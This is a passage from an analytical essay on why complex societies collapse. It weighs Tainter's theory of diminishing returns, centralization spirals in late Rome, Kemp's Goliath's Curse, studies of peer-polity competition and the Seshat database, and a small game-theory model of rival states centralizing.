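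Schunck and colleagues concede that the rule against returning to work is a ratchet that leaves collapse "hardwired into the system". They defend the rule by arguing that Tainter found few societies that simplified themselves voluntarily, and that power structures are much easier to create than to remove. Both points are plausible, but they are assumptions of the model, not results.

Most of the early gain from administrators comes from splitting the workforce into two groups, because the equation applies diminishing returns to each group separately. One group of 400 workers produces 400^0.75, or about 89 units before multiplying by R, while two groups of 200 together produce about 106. Even if c is set to 1, so that coordination makes nobody more productive, 20 administrators still raise output to 1.13 per member.

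The model contains only one society, so it cannot show how rivals would affect the outcome. Rivals might conquer a state with an oversized bureaucracy, or frighten it into cutting that bureaucracy early. Schunck and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier simulation of competing premodern societies, in which collapse became less likely as societies grew complex and farmed intensively on a large scale. In that simulation, the food supply limited the size of the warrior class. A real state's risk of collapse may therefore depend on whether anything stops its administration from outgrowing the resources that support it.

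### Can the theory be tested?

Testing Tainter's theory on real societies would require a measure of complexity, and none is widely accepted. According to the website Resilience, his treatment of complexity drew criticism when the book came out, including from the anthropologist Edmund Leach. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* similarly complains that he uses the word loosely for everything from farming and fuel to research, education and government. Returns may be falling in one of these and rising in another, and there is no obvious way to add them up.

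Benefits are even harder to measure than costs. Tainter argues that Rome's huge spending after the third century brought no increased return, because it only preserved what the empire already had. But the return should be measured against what would have happened without the spending. By Tainter's own account, Diocletian's reforms kept the empire alive longer, and the western half lasted about 170 years after Diocletian left office. If the alternative was collapse around 300, the return on those reforms was very large.

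The theory also fits almost any outcome. Tainter says a society with rising costs may collapse as Rome did, simplify as Byzantium did, or keep growing more complex by finding new resources, as Europe did with its colonies and then with fossil fuels. He attributes Europe's escape partly to luck. A historian can choose the right path once the outcome is known, but the theory would be much more convincing if it could predict the path beforehand.

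Tainter claims only that a complex society becomes vulnerable if declining returns continue unchecked, not that every complex society reaches them. But he also writes that such a society needs little more than time for an overwhelming disaster to become probable. If so, a society's survival never counts against the theory, because the disaster may still come. A fair test would rank states by a fixed measure, such as tax paid per person compared with deaths from raids and famine, before looking at which of them fell.

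### Byzantium and other cases of cutting back

The Eastern Roman, or Byzantine, Empire is the most important exception to the ratchet. In the seventh century the empire lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces, to the Arabs. Jones puts the loss at about four-fifths of its revenue. Arab forces raided Asia Minor nearly every year for two centuries.

A government in that position could hardly extract more from its remaining taxpayers the way Diocletian had. The emperor Heraclius halved pay in 616, and the government halved military pay again around 659. According to Tainter, it then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service, so the army fed itself. It simplified the tax administration and merged civil government in the provinces into the military. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. But the soldiers were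 now defending their own farms, and they fought better. After 840 the empire nearly doubled in size, and by the early eleventh century it was the leading power in Europe and the Near East.

Tainter calls this deliberate simplification "truly rare" and argues that institutions usually try it only when they can no longer afford to continue as before. The Byzantine case fits that description, so "deliberate" may be too strong, because a state that has lost most of its income has to cut pay whatever its strategy. Another reason for caution is that nearly two centuries passed between the second pay cut and the great expansion, and much else changed in that time, including the strength of the empire's enemies.

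Even so, the case shows that a large state can shed much of its complexity without falling. This state did so during a war for survival, which counts against Tainter's separate argument that a state competing with its equals cannot safely simplify alone.

Earlier Roman emperors had cut back under much less pressure. Tainter records that Hadrian gave up Trajan's expensive conquests in Mesopotamia and Assyria, and that Antoninus Pius tried to reduce the number of officials and sold some imperial estates. Antoninus left Marcus Aurelius a large surplus. These reversals were modest, and Hadrian spent heavily on other things, but they still suggest that states cut back more often than the model implies.

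### Does cheap information processing change the curve?

Tainter expected information processing, among other things, to require more and more resources. As a group grows, its communication load grows faster than its membership. For example, 10 people form 45 possible pairs, while 100 people form 4,950. Eventually the group needs a hierarchy to sort the messages, and its members need longer and more expensive training.

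Computers might change this by letting fewer people do the same coordination. Tainter accepts this possibility and includes the "Information Revolution", along with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, among the rare transformations that alter the relation between costs and benefits. His example is the American military, which had become far more complex since the 1970s through its use of sensors, satellites and software. The technology was expensive, but with precise targeting the armed forces wasted less ammunition and needed fewer weapons platforms and people.

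He nevertheless holds that "all solutions to the problem of complexity are temporary", because industrial societies keep producing more complexity. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) likewise interprets his theory as allowing innovation to change the curve and so delay the decline. The paper adds that the comparison may be unreliable because modern economies are far larger and more interdependent than the societies he studied.

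The equation from the network model shows roughly how long such a delay could be. With 20 administrators and c at 1.05, a shock pushes output below the society's needs about once every eight periods. If technology raised c to 2, so that coordinated labour counted double, these shortfalls would occur only about once every 740 periods, and administrators would accumulate so slowly that the ratchet would hardly matter. But if the society's needs also grew by about 35 per cent, shortfalls would be as frequent as before.

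Whether better technology prevents decline or only postpones it therefore depends on how quickly demands catch up. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) argues that solving problems usually makes a society more complex, which forces it to use more resources, so conservation alone cannot be enough. But his 2006 figures on the production of knowledge are too old to settle the point. The series for education ends in 1960, for patents in 1958 and for health care in 1982, all before computing became cheap.

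Automated processing would also make complexity harder to measure. Both models measure it by the size of the bureaucracy. If software checks permits and tax returns, a government can dismiss half its clerks while doubling the number of rules it enforces. By that measure the state would have become simpler, although by Tainter's definition, which includes controls on behaviour, it might have become more complex.

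The people who bear the remaining costs may have trouble making leaders aware of them. Tainter observes that in a hierarchy the benefits of complexity often go to those at the top while those at the bottom bear the costs, and that information about those costs often doesn't reach the top accurately. This unequal division is one reason Kemp, who compiled the database of premodern states, writes of diminishing returns on extraction rather than on complexity. Better data could help leaders see what their rules cost farmers and shopkeepers, if they chose to collect it. But cheaper administration weakens the budget pressure that led Antoninus Pius to cut back, since a rule that costs the treasury almost nothing can stay in force long after it stops being useful.

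## Collapse explained by power concentrating at the centre

Tainter's theory applies to any complex society, including one whose towns run their own affairs. In other explanations, the concentration of power itself causes collapse. The simplest is the centralization spiral, in which each takeover by the centre helps cause the next. It goes further than Flannery's linearization, which describes a single takeover.

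Suppose a town pays for its bridge, drains and night watch out of bridge tolls and market fees. A flood destroys the bridge, and the town can't afford a new one. The provincial government builds it and reasonably keeps the tolls. The town's mason loses his steady work and moves away, and the council, with half its income gone, stops clearing the drains. When the drains flood the market, the province takes over both the drains and the market fees, and then the town can't pay the watch. Each takeover dealt with a real problem. But the province now runs the bridge, drains and night watch in this town, and perhaps in forty others, though its officials seldom visit.

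The total number of takeovers depends on how many new failures each one causes. If each causes half a failure on average, there will be two takeovers in total, including the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). At nine-tenths, there will be ten. At one or more, takeovers continue until the centre has nothing left to take from the towns. Weak loops may be common and fairly harmless, and only a strong one could bring down a state.

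### How to recognise the loop

A strong state in trouble for other reasons can look like one weakened by centralization. An invasion or a plague can ruin towns and enlarge the central government at the same time, without either change causing the other. The centre also tends to take over the towns that are doing worst, so the towns it runs will look worse than the rest even if its officials do an excellent job. And sometimes a town loses a skill it no longer needs, such as minting its own coins.

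To show the loop at work, a historian would need evidence that local revenue and skill declined faster after a takeover than before it, and faster than in similar towns that kept control. The next failures would then appear in services that depended on the lost money or people, while services with their own funding held up. The centre would also struggle to hand anything back, because nobody in the town could still do the work.

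### Diocletian and the town councils

Tainter counts Diocletian's reforms mainly as an expense, but they are also the best-known candidate for a centralization spiral. In the first two centuries AD, emperors left most everyday government to about 2,000 towns. Each had a council of local landowners who collected imperial taxes, maintained roads and water supplies, and often paid for public buildings themselves. Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, roughly doubled the number of provinces to about 100, so that each governor had fewer towns to supervise.

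The central government was still small by modern standards. Historians estimate that the late empire had 30,000 to 35,000 salaried civil officials for perhaps 50 to 60 million people. That is one official for every 1,400 to 2,000 people, whereas Britain today has about one public employee for every 12. The emperors could not replace the councils and still relied on them to collect taxes.

During the fourth century, emperors confiscated many of the lands and local taxes that paid for town services. Julian gave them back in the early 360s, but his successors took them again and later returned about a third of the income. Town councillors remained personally liable for any shortfall in the imperial taxes. The richer ones escaped by obtaining a post in the imperial service, a seat in the senate or an office in the Church, any of which could free them from council duties. The growing central government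 therefore drew away the people the towns most needed. The Theodosian Code, a collection of imperial laws published in 438, contains 192 laws about town councillors, many of them ordering runaways back to their duties. Around 500, the eastern emperor Anastasius sent his own officials to oversee tax collection in the towns.

This looks a lot like the spiral, with lost revenue, lost talent and then another takeover. The timing is less convincing, because emperors had been sending commissioners to sort out town finances since about the year 100, and building in many towns had slumped during the third-century invasions and civil wars, before Diocletian came to power. The 192 laws may show that councils were emptying everywhere, or only that emperors kept answering complaints from particular towns. In North Africa, many councils went on repairing baths and temples throughout the fourth century.

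The eastern half of the empire is a bigger problem for the theory. It had the same reforms and the same laws about councillors, yet it outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. The loop may well have weakened the towns, but it did not by itself bring down the state.

The central government was still trying new methods and dropping some that failed. Diocletian's edict of 301, which set maximum prices for wheat and hundreds of other goods, soon had no practical effect. His system of four rulers broke down in civil war, and Constantine restored rule by one emperor. Emperors had debased the silver coinage for two centuries, but Constantine's gold coin, the solidus, kept its value for about 700 years. Adaptive capacity seems to have fallen in the towns, but the central government still had some.

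### The adaptive cycle and the rigidity trap

Ecologists studying forests arrived at a similar worry. Their adaptive cycle, which Redman and Kinzig brought to archaeology, has four phases. In the first, exploitation, fast-growing plants colonise ground opened by a fire. March used the same word differently, to mean refining a known method. In the second phase, conservation, the forest slowly accumulates wood and nutrients, and its parts become tightly bound. In the third, release, a fire or a plague of insects breaks up what has accumulated. In the last, reorganization, the survivors form a new system, which may be the same kind of forest or something quite different.

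Small cycles run inside larger ones. A patch of trees can burn and regrow many times during the life of a forest, reseeded each time by its surroundings. If the patches are too closely connected, one fire can burn the whole forest. Ecologists usually assume that the small units change quickly and the large ones preserve what the small ones need to recover. Redman and Kinzig argue that human societies often work the other way round. Farming families may keep the same customs for centuries while a dynasty falls in a year. If they are right, a government that erodes local practice destroys what people would need to rebuild after a collapse.

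The cycle is hard to apply because its length is open to interpretation, which lets the theory describe almost any history. Redman and Kinzig concede that a series of Mesopotamian dynasties could count as many short cycles or as phases of one long one.

A society in a rigidity trap stays in the conservation phase too long by suppressing anything new. Similarly, when foresters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up and the fire that finally escapes is enormous. The more rigid a society is, the worse its eventual transformation is predicted to be.

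### Three societies in the US Southwest

In *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest*, Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues (2008) tested this prediction on three farming societies that underwent major change between about 1130 and 1450. They ranked the societies from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest) on 20 archaeological variables and averaged the ranks. Half the variables measured how severe the transformation was, including how many people it affected, whether they left, and signs of disease or violence. The other half measured how rigid each society was beforehand, based on integration (how far people lived in large settlements with shared public buildings), hierarchy (differences in houses, in burials and in access to those buildings) and conformity (how alike people's pottery and houses were).

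| Average rank | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of transformation | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Rigidity, all variables | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Integration only | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Hierarchy only | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Conformity only | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Mimbres people suffered least. Their houses varied a good deal, and there is little sign of a ruling group. When conditions worsened in the twelfth century, many of them moved from villages into scattered hamlets, and people reoccupied some of the villages within a century.

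At Mesa Verde, public buildings became more exclusive in the decades before people left, and attackers killed at least 41 people at one village, Castle Rock Pueblo. About 10,000 people lived in the core area in 1260, and by 1280 it was almost empty. This was part of the departure from the Four Corners region for which Scheffer and colleagues found no warning sign. Many of those who left went south, and their descendants include today's Pueblo peoples.

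The Hohokam of the Phoenix Basin stayed where they were. More than 90 per cent of them lived in large settlements beside a canal system that watered over 16,000 acres, and walls surrounded many of their platform mounds. Skeletons from the Pueblo Grande site show anaemia, bone loss and early death. The population dwindled over generations until the canal system was gone.

The three cases fall in the predicted order, but a random order would match one time in six. Three of the severity variables were also missing for the Hohokam. On the seven available for all three societies, Mesa Verde scores 2.3 and the Hohokam 2.4, which almost closes the gap between them. Rigidity and severity also overlap in the test, because Hegmon and colleagues counted poor health as part of the severity of the transformation but also say that enduring such hardship beforehand may be a sign of rigidity.

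The match comes from integration and hierarchy, while conformity does not fit at all. The Hohokam score lowest on conformity, even though it is the closest of the three measures to the definition of the trap, which is about suppressing new ideas. This moderately supports the view that concentrated power makes collapse worse, but gives less support to the view that it does so by suppressing variety.

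None of the three was a state, so none had a capital that could take over local functions. Most of the causes that Hegmon and colleagues suggest for Hohokam rigidity have little to do with rulers. The regional trading network had dissolved in the late eleventh century, leaving farmers with few contacts elsewhere. The canals protected them from dry years but tied them to nine natural reefs in the river, where water could enter the canals. Malnourished farmers also can't risk a new crop that might fail. The people of Mesa Verde probably did better at the end because they had somewhere to go.

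### Kemp's Goliath

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) makes the broadest case that concentrated power undermines itself. He divides power into control over decisions, resources, information and the means of violence, all amplified by the size and health of the population. He uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their energy and labour. He defines societal collapse as the rapid and lasting loss of all these kinds of power together.

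Wismayer explains in *Humanity's Endgame* that three conditions allow a Goliath to grow: a resource that is easy to see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. Kemp now counts data as a lootable resource too, and he thinks mass surveillance makes land harder to leave than ever.

His explanation for the fall is diminishing returns on extraction, whereas Tainter's is diminishing returns on complexity. For example, in a hypothetical valley that produces 1,000 sacks of grain, the lord takes a tenth with the help of 10 guards, who each eat 2 sacks. After feeding them, he keeps 80 sacks. If he takes 30 per cent, some farmers leave and the harvest falls to 850, and he needs 60 guards, but he still keeps 135 sacks. At 50 per cent, the harvest falls to 600 and he needs 120 guards. He keeps only 60 sacks, while the farmers' share has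 fallen from 900 to 300.

A sensible lord would stop at 30 per cent, but if several nobles compete for status and each takes his own cut, none has much reason to stop. A drought then hits farmers who have no reserves and little wish to defend their rulers. Tainter's theory predicts rising administrative costs before a collapse, while Kemp's predicts rising inequality.

Kemp does find rising inequality before collapse. At Çatalhöyük in Turkey, one of the earliest large settlements, economists estimate that a standard measure of inequality doubled in three centuries, and people abandoned the site within a few more centuries. According to Wismayer, bigger gaps between houses, richer elite graves and more monuments preceded decline in almost every case. But prosperous societies also build monuments, so we also need to know how many societies became more unequal without collapsing.

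The lifespans he reports are also weaker evidence than they seem. The average state lasted 326 years, while empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged only 155. Size may make states more fragile, but short-lived states are more likely to be missing from the record if they were small, which inflates the average for small states. Size is also different from central control.

Kemp claims that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. He reports that a decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent, and that most measures had improved even relative to neighbouring countries. The comparison leaves out the famine of 1991 and 1992, which killed some 200,000 people or more. He also argues that by the end of the western Roman empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been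 if earlier trends had continued. That figure is right only if people would otherwise have kept getting taller for centuries. Height also depends on disease and crowding, so people may have grown taller after the fall partly because there were fewer of them.

### What the reviewers dispute

Few reviewers dispute the range of Kemp's book. Kilian (2025), in *The Cost of Greatness*, finds the argument generally persuasive, and Smaje (2026), in *Remember David*, praises a clear framework that still leaves room for historical subtlety. The most common complaint is that the book attributes too much to one cause. Stephen Riggins, in Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), thinks Kemp surely exaggerates the harm done by inequality and says little about the culture that gave people's lives meaning. The Irish Times' *Goliath’s Curse* (2025) calls the book powerful but finds Kemp occasionally too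 sure of his claims.

In *Messy versus Tidy* (2026), a review for the Dublin Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright calls Kemp's three conditions for domination a compelling insight but says they are hard to reconcile with the claim that people are naturally peaceful. He argues that if states grew by exploiting chances for violence, it would be odd if the people who took those chances had hated doing so. He also criticizes Kemp for writing that corruption tends to increase over time and then, four sentences later, that premodern states offered even more opportunities for it.

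The origin of states is also disputed. Otchere (2026), in *‘Goliath's Curse’*, considers Kemp's account of it debatable but accepts that the rise of Goliaths mattered a great deal. Kemp's argument about collapse could hold even if he were wrong about origins, but it would be weakened more if inequality proved just as common in states that lasted.

### Well-governed states that fell hard

*Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton et al., 2020) compared 30 premodern states and found no clear sign that those that restrained their rulers lasted longer, as they should have if concentrated power were the main danger. It scored each state on public goods, its ability to hear complaints and control officials, and the limits it placed on its rulers. The more authoritarian states kept the main features of their government for 152 years on average, and the better-governed ones for 166. Co-author Gary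 Feinman told the Field Museum (2020) that good governance may have helped states last slightly longer, but a 14-year gap in so small a sample could easily be chance.

The better-governed states had fewer tax revolts and succession crises, but their collapses tended to be more severe. Among 19 states whose collapse was clearly major or clearly minor, those with a major collapse had higher scores for good government. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

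Blanton and colleagues explain this partly by how each state raised its revenue. A ruler who depends on taxes from willing citizens loses income when he loses their trust, unlike one who lives off his own mines or estates. Their second explanation is that the better-governed states had also built roads and markets that tied distant groups together, so more broke down when the government failed. This is close to Flannery's hypercoherence and does not depend on whether the ruler was a tyrant.

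The researchers' examples all involve leaders who abandoned the standards of their predecessors. Under the Ming dynasty in China, the founding emperor funded thousands of schools and village granaries, but a later one used palace eunuchs to enrich himself outside the normal administration. In India, the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb dropped his dynasty's religious neutrality and taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims. In Rome, Commodus preferred fighting as a gladiator to governing. After his murder the empire entered a long crisis, and 51 men claimed the throne between 235 and 260. The researchers call the leaders' behaviour inexplicable, so a central part of their theory remains unexplained.

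Good government, as this study measures it, is also different from decentralization. The Ming had a large central bureaucracy and scored high partly because they controlled their officials well. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether towns should run themselves. They do suggest that a centralized state can serve its people well for a long time, but may then depend heavily on the character of whoever is in charge.

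### Crisis first, centralization second

Venice, the fourth example, had spread power among its leading families for centuries and could remove its chief magistrate, the doge. By the 1620s its trade was shrinking, and the Council of Ten did little when the doge's family broke the rules. The Great Council then gave the Ten even more power. Power became more concentrated after decline had begun, much as Diocletian's reforms came after fifty years of invasion and civil war. The republic survived until 1797. If states centralize when they are already in danger, any simple comparison will make centralization look dangerous even if it does no harm.

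Some centralized states also lasted a very long time. The Byzantine Empire survived for over 1,000 years under emperors in Constantinople, and the Ming ruled for 276 years, well above Kemp's average for an empire of that size. Decentralized societies failed too, including the Classic Maya, who lived in competing city-states, and Mesa Verde, which had no emperor.

Poland-Lithuania is the clearest case of failure through too little central power. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had agreed. Under Augustus III, who reigned for thirty years from 1733, only one session passed any laws. Russia, Prussia and Austria, all with much stronger central governments, took a large part of the country in 1772. In 1791 Polish reformers abolished this veto and strengthened the government. Russia invaded the following year, and by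 1795 the three neighbours had divided up the rest.

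## Why rival states copy one another, and when they do not

The Polish reformers of 1791 wanted to give their country the kind of central government that had helped Russia, Prussia and Austria take so much of its territory. Fear of a stronger neighbour is the most obvious reason to copy one. But governments also copy rivals they have little reason to fear, and some frightened governments defend themselves in other ways. A state's reasons for copying affect what it copies, how thoroughly, and whether it could stop.

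### Peer polities

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew used the term "competitive emulation" in explaining how clusters of small early states grew up side by side. In an interview recorded in 2008, he recalled looking for an alternative to the common assumption among archaeologists that civilisation spread outwards from a few advanced centres. He found one in the early Greek city-states, which formed independently and developed through trading, competing and sometimes fighting with one another. He saw much the same pattern in Sumer, in Shang China and among the Etruscans.

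Renfrew used the term "peer polities" for neighbouring, independent political units of roughly equal standing that trade, compete and fight with one another. Cherry and Renfrew's *Peer Polity Interaction and Socio-Political Change* (1986), a volume with ten case studies, examines why these polities develop similar institutions, beliefs and buildings when no single ruler governs them all. The processes it covers include imitation, competition, war and the exchange of goods and information.

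Competitive emulation is one of several reasons states come to share a practice, and the result can look the same whatever the reason. Two neighbouring cities may both use coins because one envied the other's wealth, because merchants carried coins between them, or because both had mercenaries to pay. Rivalry is easier to recognise when the copy has little practical use. In the sixth century BC, Samos and Ephesus began gigantic temples within a few decades of each other. The temples showed visitors how rich each city was but had no military use.

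The assumption of rough equality also needs checking. The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn (1998) argued on a scholarly mailing list that researchers should examine how each system worked rather than assume either hierarchy or equal development. Researchers who study only a region's largest cities will find mostly equal relations, because they leave out the villages that fed those cities.

### Tainter's competitive spiral

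Renfrew's city-states mostly gained from their rivalry, but Tainter saw that rivalry could also ruin them. In his general theory, people abandon a state when its burdens outweigh its benefits. Tainter argues that peer polities lack this option, because a state that simplifies its government risks takeover by a neighbour. Each must keep its army and administration at its rivals' level, even when it gains little by doing so. If two cities each expand their armies from 100 men to 300 by recruiting farmers, each loses 200 farmers and neither is safer. Abandoning their rulers would not free ordinary people either, because a similar regime next door would take over. Tainter thinks this helps explain why European peasants demanded a say in government instead.

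In his account, one state may end the spiral by conquering the rest and living off their land and labour, as Rome and the Chinese state of Qin did. Otherwise, all the rivals become exhausted at about the same time and fall together. He argues that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, because any strong neighbour would take over a state that fell alone.

Tainter's main example of a joint collapse is the Maya, whose southern states he describes as falling within a few decades of one another. The dates now look more spread out. The last known inscribed dates are 799 at Palenque, 822 at Copán, 869 at Tikal and 909 at Toniná. Northern cities such as Uxmal and Chichén Itzá were growing while many southern ones emptied. Scholars have since learned from deciphered inscriptions that the kings of Tikal and Calakmul were overlords of many lesser kings, so these states were less equal than Tainter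 supposed. Lake sediments point to repeated droughts in the ninth and tenth centuries, which could have brought down neighbours at roughly the same time whether or not they had copied one another. The strain of rivalry might still explain why the Maya coped so badly with drought, but the timing of the collapses isn't enough to show this.

Tainter is more cautious about the Mycenaeans, who ruled Late Bronze Age Greece from palaces, and says only that a competitive spiral was possible there. He reasons that conquest in China brought vast lands and populations, while conquering a small Greek state brought little, so the Greek rivals kept funding armies that could never recover their expense. The timing fits better here, since fires destroyed several palaces within a few decades of 1200 BC. Mycenae and Tiryns had also spent heavily on walls and protected water supplies in the previous century.

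But Pylos seems to have had no comparable wall when it burned. The Hittite Empire in Anatolia and the port of Ugarit in Syria fell in the same period, and neither belonged to the cluster of small Greek states. Some scholars doubt that the palaces were independent, because Hittite letters mention a single "Great King" of Ahhiyawa, probably a Mycenaean realm. If they are right, the palaces were not rival states that could have exhausted one another.

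Joint collapse also looks unusual among Tainter's examples. Besides the Maya and the Mycenaeans, he lists the later Greek city-states, the ancient and medieval Italian ones, the Warring States of China, and Europe after Rome. Conquerors absorbed the Greek, ancient Italian and Chinese states, most medieval Italian cities lost their independence to larger powers, and Europe still has many states. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui warns against treating Europe as the norm and ancient China, where one state came to dominate the rest, as a deviant case. Renfrew also recalled that his clusters tended to end under one dominant power.

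Tainter applied the argument to his own time in 1988, writing that no modern nation could collapse alone because another state would absorb it, a powerful ally or an international lender would rescue it, or its people would have to bear the cost of keeping it going. Three years later Somalia's government fell, and no neighbour annexed the country. The Soviet Union, one of the two rivals he had in mind, broke up the same year, while the United States stayed intact. Since the fifteen successor states kept functioning governments, Tainter could reasonably call this a change of regime rather than a collapse. Even so, one side had left the superpower competition without being conquered. Russia cut its forces to a fraction of the Soviet total in the 1990s, and its nuclear weapons still deterred an invasion. Whether a state can safely withdraw from such competition depends on how dangerous it is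 to be weak, which varies a great deal.

States that copy one another could also collapse together, even if none of them were exhausted, because they would share the same weaknesses. Provinces that all plant one variety of wheat run a similar risk, since a single disease could ruin all their harvests.

### Fear, respectability and the means to copy

Political scientists usually begin with Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where Waltz argued that states must look after themselves because no higher authority protects them. Those that fall behind suffer, so states imitate the military methods of the most successful. He called this pressure competition and paired it with socialization, through which states learn to behave as other states expect. For example, the Bolsheviks came to power in 1917 expecting to do without traditional diplomacy, but in 1922 their diplomats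 signed a treaty with Germany.

Waltz's theory predicts that states will generally become more alike, but not which will copy which. João Resende-Santos made it more precise in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), a study of South America. He argued that states copy methods that have succeeded in war, and that the most threatened states copy soonest and most thoroughly. Prussia's methods had succeeded against France in 1871. Chile, which had just taken territory from Peru and Bolivia and feared revenge, hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885 to retrain its army. Argentina followed as its border dispute with Chile grew more dangerous. Chile introduced compulsory military service in 1900 and Argentina in 1901. Brazil faced less danger and moved more slowly, passing a conscription law in 1908 but not holding its first draft lottery until 1916.

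Peru fits this pattern less well. After losing to Chile, it had good reason to copy the German army, which had beaten France, yet in 1896 it hired a French mission. Perhaps French prestige had survived the defeat, or perhaps Peru did not want instructors from Germany because Germany was training Chile's army.

One explanation from sociology centres on prestige. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organisations of all kinds resemble one another: demands from those an organisation depends on, the shared standards of trained professionals, and uncertainty. Managers who do not know what works tend to copy an organisation that looks successful, which makes their own organisation look respectable whether or not it performs better. One of their examples is late nineteenth-century Japan, which sent officials to study the police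 and courts in France and the navy and postal system in Britain.

Copying from fear and copying for respectability should leave different evidence. A frightened government has reason to test its new army and drop whatever fails. A government that wants to look modern will care more about the parts that foreigners and voters can see, and may copy even when nobody threatens it. In practice the motives mix, as when Brazil ordered powerful new battleships from Britain before the First World War and Argentina and Chile then ordered their own.

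A state that wants a rival's methods must also be able to adopt them. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption depends on how much a new method costs and how much it forces an organisation to change. Aircraft carriers are extremely expensive and require a navy to rebuild itself around pilots, so few countries have operated a carrier fleet. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a different kind of organisation. Many newer groups took it up, while long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. By the same reasoning, a police force can adopt ready-made surveillance software more easily than an army can adopt command software that changes who gives orders.

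These explanations are compatible, since fear or prestige can make a state want to copy a rival while money and organisation limit how much it can copy. But none of them implies that copying leads to centralization. The Prussian army had a powerful General Staff, but it also expected officers in the field to use their own judgement. States copy whatever seems to have won, so copying will centralize them only if the winner is centralized or appears to be. A system may look more centralized than it is, because a visiting delegation can see a headquarters and an organisation chart far more easily than it can see how much freedom a captain has, so a state could copy a fairly flexible system and end up with a rigid one.

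### Military technology and the growth of states

These theories cover decades, but Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, looked for the effects of military competition over almost the whole period since farming began. They used the Seshat database, which covers 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900, and measured each society's size, its number of levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They tried every combination of 17 possible causes, more than 100,000 combinations, to find which best predicted each measure a century later, given its level at the start of that century.

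The spread of iron weapons and cavalry was the strongest predictor of size, hierarchy and specialised government. Productive farming also helped predict them. A broader measure of the variety of weapons and armour predicted hierarchy and specialised government, but its effect on size was not statistically significant. Public works, irrigation, trade, class divisions and religion added little or no consistent predictive power.

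In the equation for size, the arrival of both iron and cavalry slightly more than doubles population over the following century (an increase of 0.32 units, where each unit is roughly a tenfold increase). Very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry in each major part of Eurasia.

This is good evidence that military competition and larger, more complex states occurred together, but much weaker evidence that states copied one another. If a kingdom with cavalry conquers ten neighbours without it, the database will show a bigger state and more cavalry, even though no state copied another. Turchin and colleagues describe something similar in Hawaii, where Kamehameha I used Western weapons to unite islands that at least four chiefdoms had ruled when James Cook arrived in 1778. Because the data are recorded at 100-year intervals, imitation and conquest are very hard to tell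 apart.

There are also fewer independent cases than it seems. The researchers note that mounted warfare began only once, on the steppe north of the Black Sea, and spread from there. Its inventors had no state, which the researchers see as an advantage because it means large states cannot have caused the invention. But a single origin also means that the strongest predictor mostly reflects one chain of events, and anything else that spread across Eurasia at the same time could account for part of its effect.

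*Rise of the war machines*, a separate analysis of the same database, found that military technology advanced with world population, contact between regions and key inventions such as iron-working and riding. The size and sophistication of individual states played no major role. The apparent conflict with Horowitz may come from a difference in timescale. A navy that takes forty years to reorganise has fallen dangerously far behind, but that delay looks short in data recorded by the century.

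The historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History*, welcomes this kind of research but thinks it does not explain the Incas well, since they built a huge and diverse empire without horses or iron. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies. Scheidel replies that llamas do little to explain an empire of that size, and that the 2022 paper "papered over" the problem.

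Other critics have questioned the methods. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, argue that a companion study of religion could not test its own hypothesis because of problems with data, analysis and causal inference. Turchin described five of the six published commentaries on that study as quite positive. The criticism does not necessarily apply to iron and cavalry, which are easier to identify from archaeological remains than beliefs about divine punishment. Independent checks are scarce, however. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative and theoretical work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which rely on Seshat.

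Even if the result were flawless, the three measures would not show who made the decisions or how well a society noticed and corrected its mistakes.

### When rivalry becomes a trap

A simple game shows when rivals would centralize against their own interests. Two states each decide whether to centralize. If only one does, it gains 3 and its rival loses 3. If both do, these gains and losses cancel out. Any state that centralizes also loses 2 through reduced resilience. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives the state's result first and its rival's second.

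| | Rival stays decentralized | Rival centralizes |
|---|---|---|
| State stays decentralized | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| State centralizes | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each state does better by centralizing, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival stays decentralized, and −2 instead of −3 if the rival centralizes. Both therefore centralize and get −2, although each would have gotten 0 if both had stayed decentralized. Neither can go back alone without dropping to −3.

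If the loss of resilience from centralizing is 4 instead of 2, a state that centralizes alone ends up at −1, and one that follows its rival ends up at −4 when it could have stayed at −3, so neither centralizes. The prospect of a severe loss therefore protects both states, provided that their leaders take it seriously. If the leaders count only half of the loss, they act as if it were 2, and both states centralize and end up at −4. Any leader who gives the loss less than three-quarters of its true weight will make this mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the advantage over the rival is visible at once, while the lost resilience may not show until a crisis under a later government.

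Let A be the advantage of being the only state to centralize, B the loss from being the only one that does not, and C the harm leaders see in centralizing. A state will move first if A is greater than C. It will follow a rival if B is greater than C. Once both have centralized, A no longer matters, and neither can reverse course alone as long as B is greater than C.

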